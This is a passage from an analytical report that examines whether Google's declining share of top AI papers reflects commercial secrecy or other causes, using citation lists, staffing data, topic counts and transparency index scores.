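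Competition has also increased. The list always has 100 places, so an organisation that publishes the same number of equally good papers will have fewer of them on it as the field grows. Suppose Google wrote 20 of the top 100 papers one year. If everyone else's output then doubles, with the same mix of good and bad papers, and Google's stays the same, only around ten or eleven of Google's papers will make the list.

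Actual growth in 2023 was smaller. Stanford HAI counted 19.7% more AI publications than in 2022, and Maganur and Kejriwal's totals for arXiv's AI category rose 48%. The table shows roughly how many top papers Google would have had if this growth had been the only change.

| List | Google in 2022 | Expected in 2023 with 19.7% growth | Expected in 2023 with 48% growth | Actual in 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
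| Zeta Alpha, Google as a whole | 34 | 28 | 23 | 10 |
| Stanford HAI | 20 | 17 | 14 | 8 |

Growth in the number of publications can explain less than half of the fall in Google's count on Zeta Alpha's list, and at most about half of the fall on Stanford HAI's. It explains even less if many of the new papers were of little interest to other researchers. From 2023 to 2024 the number of publications rose by only 6.3%, which would have lowered Google's count from 8 to about 7.5.

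Other companies also had fewer papers among the most cited. In Stanford HAI's lists, the number of top papers written entirely by companies fell from 19 in 2022 to 7 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. The number written by companies and universities together fell less, from 35 in 2022 to 25 in 2023. The combined total for the two groups fell by 41% in 2023, from 54 to 32, while Google's count fell by 60%. If nearly all of Google's papers belong to these two groups, the total without Google fell from about 34 to 24, or 29%, which is about half of Google's percentage decline.

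### Papers funded by large companies

A study by Gnewuch and Ruas helps show whether company research in general was losing influence before 2023. They used Scopus to analyse about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They classified the papers by their acknowledged funding and compared three groups of papers published between 2018 and 2022.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | "Highly cited" papers |
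|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit bodies | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

The percentages in the last column are the study's headline result, but they are misleading because each group has a different threshold for counting a paper as highly cited. The threshold is the group's h5-index, the largest number *h* for which *h* papers from a five-year period have at least *h* citations each. The company-funded papers have an h5-index of 570, so 570 of the 4,801 papers, or 12%, had at least 570 citations. The other percentages are calculated the same way, but with thresholds of 893 citations for the second group and 380 for the third.

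This calculation also favours small groups. A group of 100 papers with 100, 99, 98 citations and so on down to 1 has an index of 50, or 50% of the group. Adding a second, identical set raises the index only to 67, or 34% of the 200 papers, although the papers are cited just as often. The group with public or non-profit funding is five times the size of the company-funded one, so it would have a lower percentage even if its papers were equally influential.

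The medians are better evidence. The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median paper with public or non-profit funding. But this comparison doesn't measure the influence of research done inside companies. Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding on about 10% of the papers, whereas Coakley and colleagues found a company author on 42.5% of their sample of conference papers. Many papers by company employees must therefore fall into the other two groups, perhaps because Google staff don't list their own employer as a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas also leave out NeurIPS.

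Its results over time are more relevant to claim 3. The share of papers at these conferences with company funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. Over the same period, other AI papers became more likely to cite company-funded work, and from 2021 they cited it more often than its share of papers would predict. Google's count in both top-100 series was also still rising, so its decline in the rankings began abruptly in 2023 rather than continuing an earlier trend.

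Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies no longer need conferences to attract attention. The LLaMA paper supports this, since Meta released it only on arXiv and it still became the most cited AI paper of 2023. A company that released its papers this way would have fewer conference papers but could keep its places among the 100 most cited. Google lost places there too, so a move away from conferences can't fully explain its decline.

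## If output fell, what besides secrecy could explain it?

A company's paper count can fall because it does less publishable research, or because it does as much but publishes less of it. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi tried to separate these explanations using data on 4,068 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006. Even companies with established research programmes published markedly less over that period, while large companies' patents increased. The researchers thought a change in publishing habits was unlikely to be the main reason. If companies had been guarding secrets, their papers should have fallen most in applied journals, which print the findings closest to products. The decline was instead sharpest in high-impact scientific journals.

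That reasoning doesn't apply to AI, where a paper like the transformer paper can be both influential science and directly useful to a competitor. For Google, better clues are which topics had fewer papers and when the decline began.

| Explanation | All topics, or only commercially sensitive ones? | When should the fall begin? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding for competitive reasons | Sensitive ones, above all language models | Early 2023 |
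| Researchers moved to Gemini and products | Any topic they left, sensitive or not | Late 2023 or 2024 |
| Departures of frequent authors | Whatever the leavers worked on | Up to a year or so after they left |
| Slower legal and ethical review | Mainly fairness, bias and other topics that could embarrass Google | Late 2020 or 2021 |
| Less interest in conferences | All topics, but only at conferences | About 2021 |

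### Researchers moved to Gemini and products

Some people at Google saw the move to products coming before the 2023 merger. Lee (2023) drafted the essay *Why did Google Brain exist?* in December 2022, while still a researcher at Brain. In it, he expected Google to steer its researchers towards language models, "first with the carrot, and then the stick". Google had for some time based promotion partly on outside recognition of a researcher's work, and Lee thought it would soon reward business value instead. Such a change would give researchers in every field less reason to write papers, even if nobody stopped them.

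Former DeepMind staff described the same shift after the merger. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there, told Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, that morale was low on the research side because "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority", though he thought the company was right to change. In August 2026 an engineer at the laboratory told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with rivals.

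People under that kind of pressure may not bother to write up results the company would have let them publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists the effort of writing a paper among the "mundane reasons" companies leave research unpublished.

Product work also changes the size of teams. *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*, a newsletter essay, describes researchers at the older DeepMind working in groups of two or three. It quotes a former employee who said a project with 50 people was "unheard of" until shortly before they left. If 48 researchers work in teams of three and each team writes one paper a year, they produce 16 papers. If all 48 instead work on one model and write one report that year, the laboratory's count falls by 94% under full or fractional counting, although nobody has withheld anything.

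Researchers need computing time too, and Google may have moved that to products as well. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that the company's computing resources have become so valuable that its own AI researchers have to queue for them. A shortage would mostly affect papers that need large experiments, and many of those are about language models, so in a count by topic it could look much like commercial secrecy. Language-model papers that need little computing, such as theoretical ones, could help distinguish the two, because a ban on sensitive findings should affect them but a shortage should not.

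The timing of the move to products fits the data fairly well. Researchers who joined Gemini in the spring of 2023 would still have had earlier papers under review, so the fall in output should appear from late 2023. Strauss and colleagues found a decline between 2023 and 2024.

The paper topics fit the reassignment explanation less well. If Google moved people from game-playing or neuroscience to language models, papers on game-playing and neuroscience should have become rarer first. Strauss and colleagues counted only papers on generative AI, the field Google was moving people into, so if the decline they found is real, reassignment alone doesn't easily explain it. Reassignment could still have contributed if researchers who used to write papers on language models now work on improving Gemini for users.

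### The AlphaFold team

The best-documented reassignment involved the researchers who built AlphaFold. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work over the previous year. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, the newspaper relied on an analysis of job moves and on people familiar with the matter, and the company confirmed the moves. In Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, a DeepMind spokesperson said many of them had happened more than a year earlier.

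Not everyone on the AlphaFold team moved to a product team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* lists moves to Gemini-based projects and to enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion, three fields in which scientists can publish. Others joined Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the laboratory's science programme, said the laboratory used to build teams around single "grand challenges" and now also builds Gemini-powered systems to help scientists with many problems.

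A more ordinary explanation is that the team had finished its work. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest in which AlphaFold succeeded, told Randolph that the breakup was "not surprising", because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed that test. Moult added that many related problems remain unsolved, including how proteins change shape as they work.

Estimates differ on how many AlphaFold authors have left the company altogether. The Financial Times reported that nearly a quarter of the full-time Google DeepMind staff who wrote the original AlphaFold papers had left. Zeki Data found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors (45%) had left. The two counts cover different groups, and Zeki may have counted people who moved to Isomorphic Labs as leavers.

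The case shows that Google DeepMind has moved researchers away from work it published freely, but it can't explain much of the data. Most of the moves came too late to affect papers from 2023 or 2024, and the AlphaFold2 paper, like the transformer paper, added only one to an annual total despite its 29 authors.

### Departures of frequent authors

The most detailed figures on departures come from Zeki's August 2026 analysis, which Nolan obtained exclusively. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. The group included research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", but not managers, executives, interns or people in customer-facing and non-technical jobs.

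Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its headcount still grew by about 27% a year. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

The ratio of hires to departures can fall without more people leaving. A laboratory that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it later hires 20 and still loses 10, the ratio is 2 to 1.

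The starting point may also be too high. DeepMind and Brain merged in the second quarter of 2023, so Brain researchers who changed their employer to "Google DeepMind" in their online profiles could look like new hires. The end point is uncertain because Zeki compiled the data in August, before the third quarter of 2026 was over, and people may take months to update a profile. Zeki also has a commercial interest in reporting dramatic shifts between laboratories, since they help publicize its talent data, which it advertises as "frontier alpha signals" that anticipate innovation.

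Still, another firm's data suggest the same thing. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found that engineers were almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse, according to Fortune (2025). This ratio doesn't show that a large share of DeepMind's staff left, because DeepMind was the larger laboratory and had more people who could leave.

Zeki also reports a net loss of expertise in language models and related systems, because 19.2% of the past year's leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of the joiners. The number of specialists probably still rose. At two joiners per leaver, 100 departures would remove about 19 specialists and 200 arrivals would add about 31.

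Departures do not explain a fall that began in 2023 well, because by Zeki's count the laboratory was hiring far more people than it lost that year. They could matter more for claim 3, on influence, because a few researchers write a large share of the best-known papers. Smith reports that 20 leading researchers behind Google's milestone papers had left over eight years. In the twelve months to November 2023, 16 former DeepMind employees founded companies, compared with seven the year before. These numbers are small for a laboratory of that size, but the losses could still reduce its influence if several of the people who left would have written one of the year's most cited papers.

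Neither Zeki's data nor SignalFire's include publications, so they don't show whether the people who left were frequent authors. An analyst could find out by tracking, by name, everyone who published at Google in 2022 and separating those who were still there in 2025 from those who had left. Departures would explain the fall if those who stayed published as much as before, but if they published less, the cause must lie inside the company.

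Even then, some decline among the researchers who stayed might be normal. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that researchers who move into industry gradually lose academic impact, but could not determine whether company policy or "industry burn-out" was responsible. A fair comparison would follow an earlier group, such as people who published at Google in 2017, for the same number of years.

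Departures can also result from secrecy. The Washington Post wrote in its 2023 report, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, that some researchers had left because of the new limits on publishing, and others because they were frustrated that Google was slow to turn its research into products. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring position worsened as it tightened its publication rules. The timing alone doesn't prove that one caused the other.

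### Papers per researcher

Zeki's growth figure is relevant to claim 2, that Google publishes less relative to its staff. The table applies 27% staff growth to a hypothetical laboratory that starts with 1,000 people and publishes 500 papers every year.

| | Staff | Papers | Papers per head |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| After one year | 1,270 | 500 | 0.39 |
| After two years | 1,613 | 500 | 0.31 |
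| After three years | 2,048 | 500 | 0.24 |

Whether this halving means that researchers publish less depends on who the laboratory hired. Suppose half of the original 1,000 staff were scientists who averaged one paper a year, and the other half were engineers who wrote none. If all 1,048 recruits are engineers, the scientists still average one paper each, and papers per head fell only because of hiring. If half of the recruits are scientists, 1,024 scientists now write the same 500 papers, or about half a paper each. The figures support claim 2 only in the second case.

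Zeki's growth rate combines the two groups, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth. Google has concentrated on Gemini, so engineers may well account for much of the growth.

For younger companies, the same calculation is clearly a poor measure of growing secrecy. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has grown by 152% a year, or about 16-fold in three years (2.52³ ≈ 16). If Anthropic had published the same number of papers each year, its output per head would have fallen by 94% over that time.

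Some of Google DeepMind's growth may have come from inside Google. In April 2024, a year after the merger, Pichai moved the model-building teams still in Google Research into Google DeepMind, according to Seer Interactive, a marketing agency. If 400 of the invented laboratory's 1,048 extra people had come from another part of the same company, a fair comparison would start from 1,400 people. Staff would then have grown by 46% over three years instead of 105%, and papers per head would have fallen by about a third, assuming the 400 had written no papers before they moved. Any papers they had written would count towards the starting total and make the fall larger.

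### Slower legal and ethical review

Google had tightened its control over some papers well before ChatGPT. In 2020 it began requiring researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on "sensitive topics". These included face analysis and the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Three employees dated the policy to June 2020, VOA Learning English reported. The policy added to an older review that checked for trade secrets.

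Google promised to change its review process for papers after a prominent researcher's departure caused a public row. In early 2021 Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, told staff that a questionnaire would help them through the process and that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes the revised process as more consistent and transparent. Researchers' complaints about lawyers in October 2021 suggest that it was still slow for some of them.

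If review were the main cause, papers on fairness and bias should have become rarer from late 2020 or 2021, while most other topics continued as before. The slower pace of publication on Google's website in 2021 fits that timing. But Google's count of highly cited papers peaked in 2022, two years after the policy began, and a constant review delay would lower the yearly total only once. Review could explain a fall after 2022 only if the process had become slower or stricter again.

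The Washington Post reported that Google's language-model researchers faced tighter rules from December 2022, when the company declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, and that a paper could need several intense reviews by senior staff. After that, it is difficult to separate legal caution from commercial secrecy by topic. A study of bias in Gemini could both embarrass Google and help a competitor, so either concern might hold it up. Papers on bias in older systems, such as face recognition, would be a better test because they have little to offer a competitor.

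Blocking a paper to protect the company's reputation is also withholding, even if the paper reveals no trade secret. Review is an innocent explanation only for papers that are eventually published, whether late or with changes.

### Less interest in conferences

Researchers may also have stopped sending some of their work to conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest this as a reason the share of conference papers with company funding fell between 2020 and 2022. Preprints are quicker and cheaper, the pandemic made researchers more used to them, and companies were trying to cut costs. The evidence is indirect, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge their funders.

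A change of venue should affect all topics and reduce the number of conference papers but not preprints. For example, if Google's researchers post 1,000 preprints a year and the share that later appears at a conference falls from 60% to 40%, Google's yearly count of conference papers falls by 200, even though it makes just as much research public. An analyst could check this by counting how many of Google's preprints from each year reached a conference within, say, 18 months.

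This explanation could account for some of Google's falling share at NeurIPS and ICML. It doesn't explain the decline that Strauss and colleagues found, because OpenAlex includes preprints. To produce that decline, Google's researchers would have had to stop posting preprints too and publish their findings only in blog posts or on the company's own site.

### Is moving researchers a decision to publish less?

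Some would object that putting researchers on products and restricting their papers were two parts of one response to competition, so reassignment isn't a separate explanation from secrecy. On this view, Google's managers moved people to Gemini knowing that they would publish less there than people doing open-ended research. Lee's essay supports the objection, because he treats Google's open publishing as a business decision from the start. In his account, publishing brought prestige, which helped with hiring, and it helped whole fields grow in directions that suited Google. Lee argued that the second benefit disappeared once a rival backed by Microsoft could profit from the same papers.

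That is a fair description of Google's motives, but the two policies have different effects on what outsiders can learn. Suppose 100 researchers who each wrote one paper a year move to Gemini, where they produce 60 publishable findings a year, and Google releases ten. Outsiders see 90 fewer papers. Google is withholding 50 findings, and the research for the other 40 papers was never done because the researchers were working on something else.

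If Google dropped its restrictions, the 50 withheld papers could appear within months. To get the other 40, it would have to move people back to open-ended research and wait for results. The 50 matter mainly to someone worried that Google knows important things about AI that the public doesn't, while a university researcher who used to build on Google's papers misses all 90.

Google could use its own records to estimate how much of the fall came from reassignment and how much from withholding. If researchers submitted fewer papers for internal approval and the company approved the usual proportion, reassignment would be the more likely cause. If they submitted as many as before and the company approved fewer, withholding would be more likely. But researchers who expect a refusal may not write the paper, and in the records that would look like a loss of interest in publishing.

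## Can publication counts reveal research that was withheld?

A yearly total can reveal withheld research only if the number of missing papers is larger than the normal variation from year to year. It is therefore a poor test of claim 4, that Google keeps back its most valuable work while the number of papers holds steady, because that work may amount to only a few papers a year. Counts by topic, publication delays and the information Google releases with each model are more direct tests. They suggest that Google now discloses less about its main models than it used to, but they can't show how many finished papers it is holding back.

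### What a yearly total can detect

A hypothetical laboratory finishes 600 papers a year, 50 each month, and has always published them immediately. In January it starts putting a tenth of them, 60 a year, under a six-month embargo. As in the earlier embargo example, half of each year's delayed papers are published the following year, so the total falls to 570 in the first year and then returns to 600.

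The table compares this embargo with other policies that begin in the same January.

| Policy | Year before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Six-month embargo on 60 papers a year | 600 | 570 | 600 | 600 |
| The same embargo, ending at the start of year 3 | 600 | 570 | 600 | 630 |
| Twelve-month embargo on 60 papers a year | 600 | 540 | 600 | 600 |
| 30 papers a year never published | 600 | 570 | 570 | 570 |
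| 150 papers a year never published | 600 | 450 | 450 | 450 |

A twelve-month embargo doubles the dip but doesn't prolong it. In year 1, an outsider could not tell the six-month embargo from a decision to suppress 30 papers a year permanently, because both give a total of 570. Even in year 2, the totals differ by only 30 papers.

A difference of 30 papers is smaller than the variation to expect from chance. A simple estimate of that variation treats publication as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so for a laboratory that averages 600 papers a year, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is √600, or about 24. The difference between two years' counts has a variance of 600 + 600 = 1,200, so its standard deviation is √1,200, or about 35. Even if the laboratory changed nothing,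 its total would fall by 30 or more in about one year out of five.

By a common rule of thumb, a change has to exceed two standard deviations before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For this laboratory, that means a fall of about 70 papers, or 12% of its output. Averaging six years of data on each side of the change reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 14, which makes a permanent loss of 30 papers a year just detectable. But few AI laboratories stay the same for 12 years. If the laboratory hired 5% more researchers and they published at the usual rate, their 30 extra papers would cancel the loss.

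Counting by half-year makes the start of an embargo slightly easier to see, because all the missing papers fall in the first six months. The laboratory publishes 270 papers in that time instead of 300. But the difference from the same months a year earlier has a standard deviation of about 24, so a fall of 30 could still easily happen by chance.

Real counts probably vary more than this, since one project can produce several papers for the same conference. ETO counts about 760 Google AI papers a year, which is a similar number, so similar limits apply to Google.

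A yearly total can therefore show that a laboratory has permanently stopped publishing a large part of its work. In the table, losing 150 papers a year lowers the total by more than four standard deviations. A total can also show the start of a very broad or long embargo, though one low year has many possible causes. It can't show a short embargo on a small share of papers, the permanent suppression of a few dozen papers a year, or the loss of a single paper, even one as important as the transformer paper.

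### When other papers fill the gap

The total can stay the same even after a large loss if the laboratory publishes more on subjects of little use to its rivals. Suppose that 120 of the 600 papers explain how to design and train language models. If the laboratory stops publishing half of these and its other researchers write 60 more papers on medicine, weather forecasting or how people use chatbots, the total is still 600. This can happen without any plan to hide the loss, because researchers who want to publish may choose subjects they expect to pass review.

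A count of the sensitive papers alone would reveal the change. A fall from 120 to 60 is more than four standard deviations (√(120 + 60) ≈ 13). Even if the laboratory withheld only 30 of the 120 papers, the fall would be just over two standard deviations (√(120 + 90) ≈ 14.5), whereas a fall of 30 in the total of 600 could easily be due to chance. But the analyst has to choose the right topic, and the company knows better than any outsider which topics are sensitive.

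Publication counts also don't show how much each document reveals. Suppose a company describes one model's architecture and training in a paper, then announces the next model in a technical report that contains only test results. Each document counts as one publication, so the yearly figure stays the same, although outsiders learn much less from the second.

### Work that leaves no record

Public registers list many clinical trials before they begin, so researchers can look for trials that never led to a paper. AI companies have no such register. Outsiders can count the papers a company published, but they can't tell what share of its finished research those papers represent.

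*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 review, shows how much this can matter. The researchers collected papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse of AI. They checked the companies' websites by hand, searched arXiv with a program, and sorted the 80 papers they found into categories.

Thirty-one papers, the largest group, were about better ways to train models from human judgements. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model. Ten were about robustness, or how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs, and nine were about testing for dangerous capabilities. The researchers found no papers on controlling an AI system that its developer can't trust.

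The researchers warn that leaving out unpublished research is "potentially a significant limitation" of their count. Companies may withhold safety research because some methods also make models more capable, so publishing them could help competitors. Other methods could be useful to foreign governments or teach attackers how to get around a company's defences. The researchers consider interpretability fairly unproblematic to publish, but think some robustness work is safer kept private.

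The number of papers published on a topic may therefore be a poor guide to how much work was done on it. Suppose the three companies had finished 20 papers on each of these two subjects, but published 19 on interpretability and only 10 on robustness. The review would have found the same numbers it did, and a reader might conclude that the companies cared almost twice as much about interpretability.

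To allow for this, the researchers also considered what companies stood to gain from each kind of research, through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or more useful products. This suggests what companies might be doing in private, but it is an informed guess and can't replace the missing count.

Papers can also be missing from a count for reasons other than secrecy. DeepMind had published on interactions between multiple AI systems, but the review has no papers in its category for safety among such systems because that work didn't fit the category's definition. An earlier version of the review left out relevant papers because of faulty code. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their own dataset seemed to be missing OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. They had only a record of an earlier version of the paper.

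The review also cannot show whether Google's safety research grew or shrank, because it leaves out Google Brain before the 2023 merger and includes it afterwards.

### Google's papers by topic

If claim 4 is true, Google should be publishing fewer papers on how to design and train language models. Some early evidence comes from *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2023), an analysis of about 17,000 arXiv papers. It found that companies accounted for a smaller share of language-model papers in 2023 than in earlier years, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less.

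The study covers only part of 2023. Moving researchers to Gemini should have lowered the count later than that, so the timing fits commercial secrecy better. But the April merger that created Google DeepMind could also have lowered the count, if the software didn't recognize the new name. Language models are a broad topic, too. The number of papers about them in arXiv's "Computers and Society" section grew 20-fold, and few of those are likely to explain how to train a model.

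*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) is evidence against a general retreat from publishing. It examined papers on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. Google and Microsoft published the most, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford University. The 163 companies in the data published 1,425 papers, an average of about nine each, but the standard deviation was 29 because a few companies published far more than the rest.

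So Google had not stopped publishing on the subject where it has the most to protect. But the ranking counts papers from the whole period studied, so a recent fall might not show in it. Google could also rank first by publishing papers that test or apply models without revealing how it trains its own.

Strauss and colleagues used narrower categories, with a language model sorting the safety and reliability papers in their study into eight groups. The five companies' papers were increasingly about alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, and about testing and evaluation. Work on ethics and bias became less common. Google had more safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities in the study.

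The growth in testing fits the idea that companies are replacing sensitive papers with less sensitive ones, since a paper can describe a test without revealing how the company trained the model. Alignment fits less well, because some alignment papers can be valuable to competitors. For example, training models on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, according to the 2024 safety review. These trends are also for all five companies combined, and Google's mix of topics may have changed differently.

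Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on problems that AI products cause in use, such as misinformation, false medical or financial information, and manipulation of users. These made up only 4% of the companies' papers. The researchers suggest that companies avoid publishing such work because it could hurt sales or be used against them in court. That would also be withholding, though not to keep results from competitors. However, the figure was only 6% for universities, which don't sell chatbots. Both figures may be low partly because of the search terms. For example, the search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients.

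The table classifies the 30 papers in Google DeepMind's own list of selected publications that are dated from 5 February to 29 November 2026, based only on their titles.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Society, economics, philosophy and how people work with AI | 11 |
| Safety, security and evaluation | 10 |
| Image, video and embedding models | 6 |
| How language models reason | 1 |
| Other | 2 |

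Typical titles are "Economic Policy for AGI" and "Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity". None of the papers appears to explain how to build or train a large general-purpose language model.

Two years earlier, the selection was more technical. Google DeepMind's list for January 2024 included a paper on distillation, which trains a smaller language model with the help of a larger one. The February list included a paper on how data, model size and method affect the fine-tuning of language models, and another on how transformers keep track of word order. All three could help a competitor build a better model.

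The list is too selective for this to prove claim 4, though it looks like strong support. The 30 papers from 2026 span almost ten months, whereas 30 from late 2023 spanned only six weeks. The number of Google conference papers has not fallen as sharply, so the laboratory's staff have probably become more selective about what they list. If so, the subjects on the list could have changed without any change in the laboratory's research.

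A fairer test would be to have experts classify random samples of Google's conference papers from 2022 and 2025 without knowing the year. The samples would have to be fairly large, because with 100 papers from each year, a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of papers about training language models would be only about two standard errors.

### How long publication takes

Publication delays are a better sign of an embargo than publication totals, because an embargo lengthens the wait for every affected paper while the policy is in force. To measure these delays, an analyst would list the new methods in each Google product and compare the product's release date with the date Google published each method. Google was already testing some ideas in products before publishing them prior to 2023, so the analyst would also need figures for older products for comparison.

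An average delay can be misleading because it leaves out research that is still secret. Suppose a laboratory releases a model with ten new methods. Two years later, it has published six of them, each six months after the release, and withheld the other four. The average delay is six months, the same as if it had published all ten on that schedule. The share still unpublished after a given time is more informative, and in this example it is 40% after two years.

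Making the list of methods is much harder. Outsiders usually learn from the company which methods a product uses, so the list would leave out the methods the company guards most closely. The measured delay is therefore likely to be shorter than the real one.

There is better evidence that Google released documents late than that it published methods late. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that Google was well behind schedule in releasing the technical report and model card for its Gemini 2.5 model. A model card is a shorter description of what a model is for, how well it performs and what its limits are. Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, and British lawmakers questioned the delay.

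A yearly count could not have detected this delay, because Gemini 2.5 and its documents all came out in 2025. The technical report adds one publication to that year's total, as it would have if Google had released it on time. This is only one case, though, and it involved documents about a finished model, so it doesn't show that Google also held back papers on the underlying research.

### What Google releases with each model

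Another approach is to look at what a company makes public when it releases a model. Stanford HAI does this for "notable" models, which Epoch AI selects by hand for reasons such as leading performance, historical importance or high citation counts. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 80 came without their training code, the software used to train them, and only four had fully open training code. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as came without it.

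These figures describe the whole field and can't show what Google did. Stanford HAI counts 80 of the 95 models as lacking training code, and the 12 that Google released could all be among the other 15. Some of the change since 2020 may come from who is building the models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 and universities only one, and a university has less reason to keep its code private.

Stanford HAI names Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that no longer disclose the number of parameters in several of their largest models. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and a model with more of them is generally larger and more expensive. These companies have also stopped disclosing how much data they used and how long training took. Stanford HAI's charts include these details for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model with 540 billion parameters.

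This is a real change at Google, and its timing roughly matches the press reports. A count of papers wouldn't show it, because the PaLM paper and a Gemini technical report each count as one. But the missing parameter count is only indirect evidence that Google is withholding methods, since a competitor couldn't learn how to train a model well just from knowing that it has 540 billion parameters. Outsiders can also recover some of the missing information. Epoch AI, for example, uses a company's hardware or a model's test results to estimate how much computing power the company used.

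### Google's scores in the Transparency Index

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. It scores companies on 100 questions about their leading models, such as whether the company has disclosed the size of its training data, with one point for each satisfactory answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition.

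| Edition | Google's score | Average for all companies |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 2023 | 40 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 47 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 41 | 41 |

Google's total is almost the same as in 2023, but that may not mean it stayed as open, because the researchers changed the questions for 2025. Only nine were unchanged, 55 were new, and the rest were revised, some to make them stricter. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

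The way the researchers collect information also affects the scores. In 2023 they searched for it themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which many companies used to disclose facts for the first time. Google submitted its own report in 2025 too. That year, companies could correct or add to their answers after seeing their draft scores, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. Google's score has fallen by six points since 2024, less than that average increase, so the fall is weak evidence of growing secrecy.

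Scores by topic show larger differences. The table compares the results for PaLM 2 in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) with those for Gemini 2.5.

| Topic | PaLM 2, 2023 | Gemini 2.5, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic information about the model | 67% | 0% |
| Capabilities | 80% | 25% |
| Computing power used in training | 14% | 11% |
| Risks | 29% | 20% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 40% | 40% |
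| Access to the model | 33% | 50% |

The biggest fall is in basic information about the model, but the new scoring exaggerates it. In 2025 a single question covered the types of input and output, the size, the components and the architecture. A company that disclosed everything except the size got no point for that question. The 2023 edition spread basic information over more questions, so partial disclosure earned partial credit. Google still scored zero in 2025, which means it fully answered none of the four questions in this group, although it had published a model card and a technical report. Amazon, OpenAI and three other companies also scored zero.

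Google was already disclosing little about computing power in 2023, so most of that secrecy predates the reported embargo. It told the researchers that exact computing figures for Gemini 2.5, combined with other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also argued that attackers could use such details to reverse-engineer the model, and that details about its training data could help people tamper with that data.

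This is unusually direct evidence because it comes from the company, not from unnamed employees. It shows that Google deliberately keeps some technical information from its competitors. But the statement is about details of one model, and a company could withhold those details while still publishing most of its research papers.

Google's level of disclosure is not unusual among its main rivals. Wan and colleagues report that Google acknowledged not disclosing information for 30 of the 100 questions, compared with 33 for Amazon. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property as reasons for withholding information on 27. Google's overall score was higher than those of OpenAI (35) and Meta (31), whose scores had fallen much further since 2024. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but it put the total cost of its small Granite model at about $10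 million. IBM probably had far less to lose by disclosing how it built that model than Google would with Gemini.

One of the index's lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores by then, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

Future scores may be a weaker measure of what Google chooses to disclose, because the European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties starting in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to raise scores in later editions. Google's score could rise for that reason even if the company holds back as many research papers as before.

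The index also covers only one leading model from each company. Google could earn every point for Gemini and still keep secret a promising method that it had not yet used in a product. Former Google researchers could reveal such a method, or a rival could discover it independently and publish it first, but outsiders still wouldn't know how many other methods remained secret.
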